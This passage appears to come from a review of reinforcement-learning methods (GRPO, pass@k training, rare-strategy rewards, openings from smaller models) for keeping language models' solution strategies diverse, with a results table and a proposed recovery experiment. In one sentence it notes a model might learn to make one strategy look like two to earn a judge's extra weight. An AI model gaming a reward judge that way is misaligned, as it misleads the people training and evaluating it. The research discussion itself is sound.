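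Training on pass@k preserves alternative methods by doing little to suppress them. It doesn't favor a second method, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on the overall success rate. A flawed shortcut that works 60% of the time already gives a pass@8 of 99.9%, so a sound method can add almost nothing on problems where the shortcut works that often. Training could favor the sound method only on problems where the shortcut usually fails, and only if the model samples the sound method there.

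### Rewards for rare strategies

He, Fried and Welleck's unlikeliness reward depends on a response's probability, and Song and colleagues' bonuses depend on its final answer. *Rewarding the Rare* instead uses the response's strategy. A language model judge groups the responses to each problem by overall approach, and correct responses with a rare approach get more weight in the update. A reworded copy of a common solution should therefore earn nothing extra.

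The paper reports better pass@k in several fields and model families, and wider coverage of the strategies people normally use on the problems. The second result is unusual in this literature because it concerns strategies directly. However, it depends on what counts as a separate strategy, and the paper acknowledges that the judge may group solutions wrongly when strategies overlap. The judge also adds computation to every training step. The model may also learn to make one strategy look like two, since the extra weight depends on how the judge groups solutions.

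The weight's effect also depends on where it enters the update. If it multiplies GRPO's advantages, it has no effect in a group where all eight responses succeed, because every advantage is zero. If seven of those responses used algebra and one used geometry, the weight would do nothing to reinforce the geometric solution, even though both methods work. Applying the weight to the rewards before subtracting the group mean would avoid this, because the rare solution would then score above the average.

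### Openings from a weaker model

All the methods so far choose among responses that the model produces by itself, but Shen and colleagues have it finish solutions started by smaller models from a different family. They let Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B write a full solution, measure the larger model's entropy at each step, and cut the solution just before the largest drop. If the entropies of four steps were 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 nats, they would keep the first two steps.

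They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 problems and averaged its results over six mathematics tests. The first column shows the percentage of training prompts with an opening.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama openings, 20% | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemma openings, 20% | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Gemma openings, 50% | 39.2% | 67.9% |
| Gemma openings, 100% | 38.6% | 68.5% |
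| Openings by Qwen2.5-7B itself, 20% | 38.1% | 68.8% |

GRPO lowered the model's pass@128 by 4.4 points. With Gemma openings in a fifth of the prompts, pass@128 fell by only 1.4 points, so the method prevented about two thirds of the loss. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it prevented a little over half. In both cases, the trained model still had lower coverage than the untrained one.

Entropy rose consistently as Shen and colleagues used openings in more of the prompts, but pass@128 was highest when 20% of prompts had them and dropped to about GRPO's level at 50%. They suggest that too many openings make training unlike the tests, where the model has to start by itself. More entropy during training did not bring more coverage here, but each setting was run only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

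Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the openings' unfamiliarity rather than to good advice. When they had another model grade the openings, most of those from the small models gave no real guidance or pointed in a wrong direction. Openings from Qwen models were better but helped less. The comparison is not clear-cut, however, because the Llama openings scored only 0.3 points higher on pass@128 than openings by Qwen2.5-7B itself.

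### Recovering strategies that training has lost

Preserving a strategy is easier than recovering it. Shen and colleagues and *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* train each version from a released model, not from one whose range of strategies GRPO has already narrowed. Their gains could therefore come entirely from losing strategies more slowly. The wider coverage of human strategies in *Rewarding the Rare* could have the same explanation, unless those strategies had disappeared before the method began to act.

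Recovery is particularly difficult with rewards for rare successes, because these rewards act only on what the model samples. Raising β₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the advantage of a lone success from 2.65 to 5.76, but the model must first produce that success. Training on pass@k has the same limitation.

Starting a response with another model's opening could get around this narrowing. Shen and colleagues measured entropy at each step of one example, before and after GRPO training. The trained model had lower entropy overall, but its entropy in the first few steps was still higher with an opening from Gemma than with one of its own. A narrowed model can therefore still respond to an unfamiliar opening, but higher entropy in one example does not show that it would return to a lost strategy. *Internalize the Temperature* comes closer to testing recovery. It restored entropy partway through a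 run and reward then rose further, but the increase could have come from the model making better use of its remaining strategies.

A direct test would start with a model that GRPO has already narrowed. Researchers would list the problems that the original model solves within 128 attempts but the narrowed one does not, and record the methods the original model used on them. They would then continue training the narrowed model with each remedy, and with plain GRPO for comparison, keeping the listed problems out of the training set. A rise in pass@128 on those problems would show that coverage had returned. Researchers could then read the new solutions to see whether the model had recovered the old methods or had learned to solve the problems with the methods it already used most.
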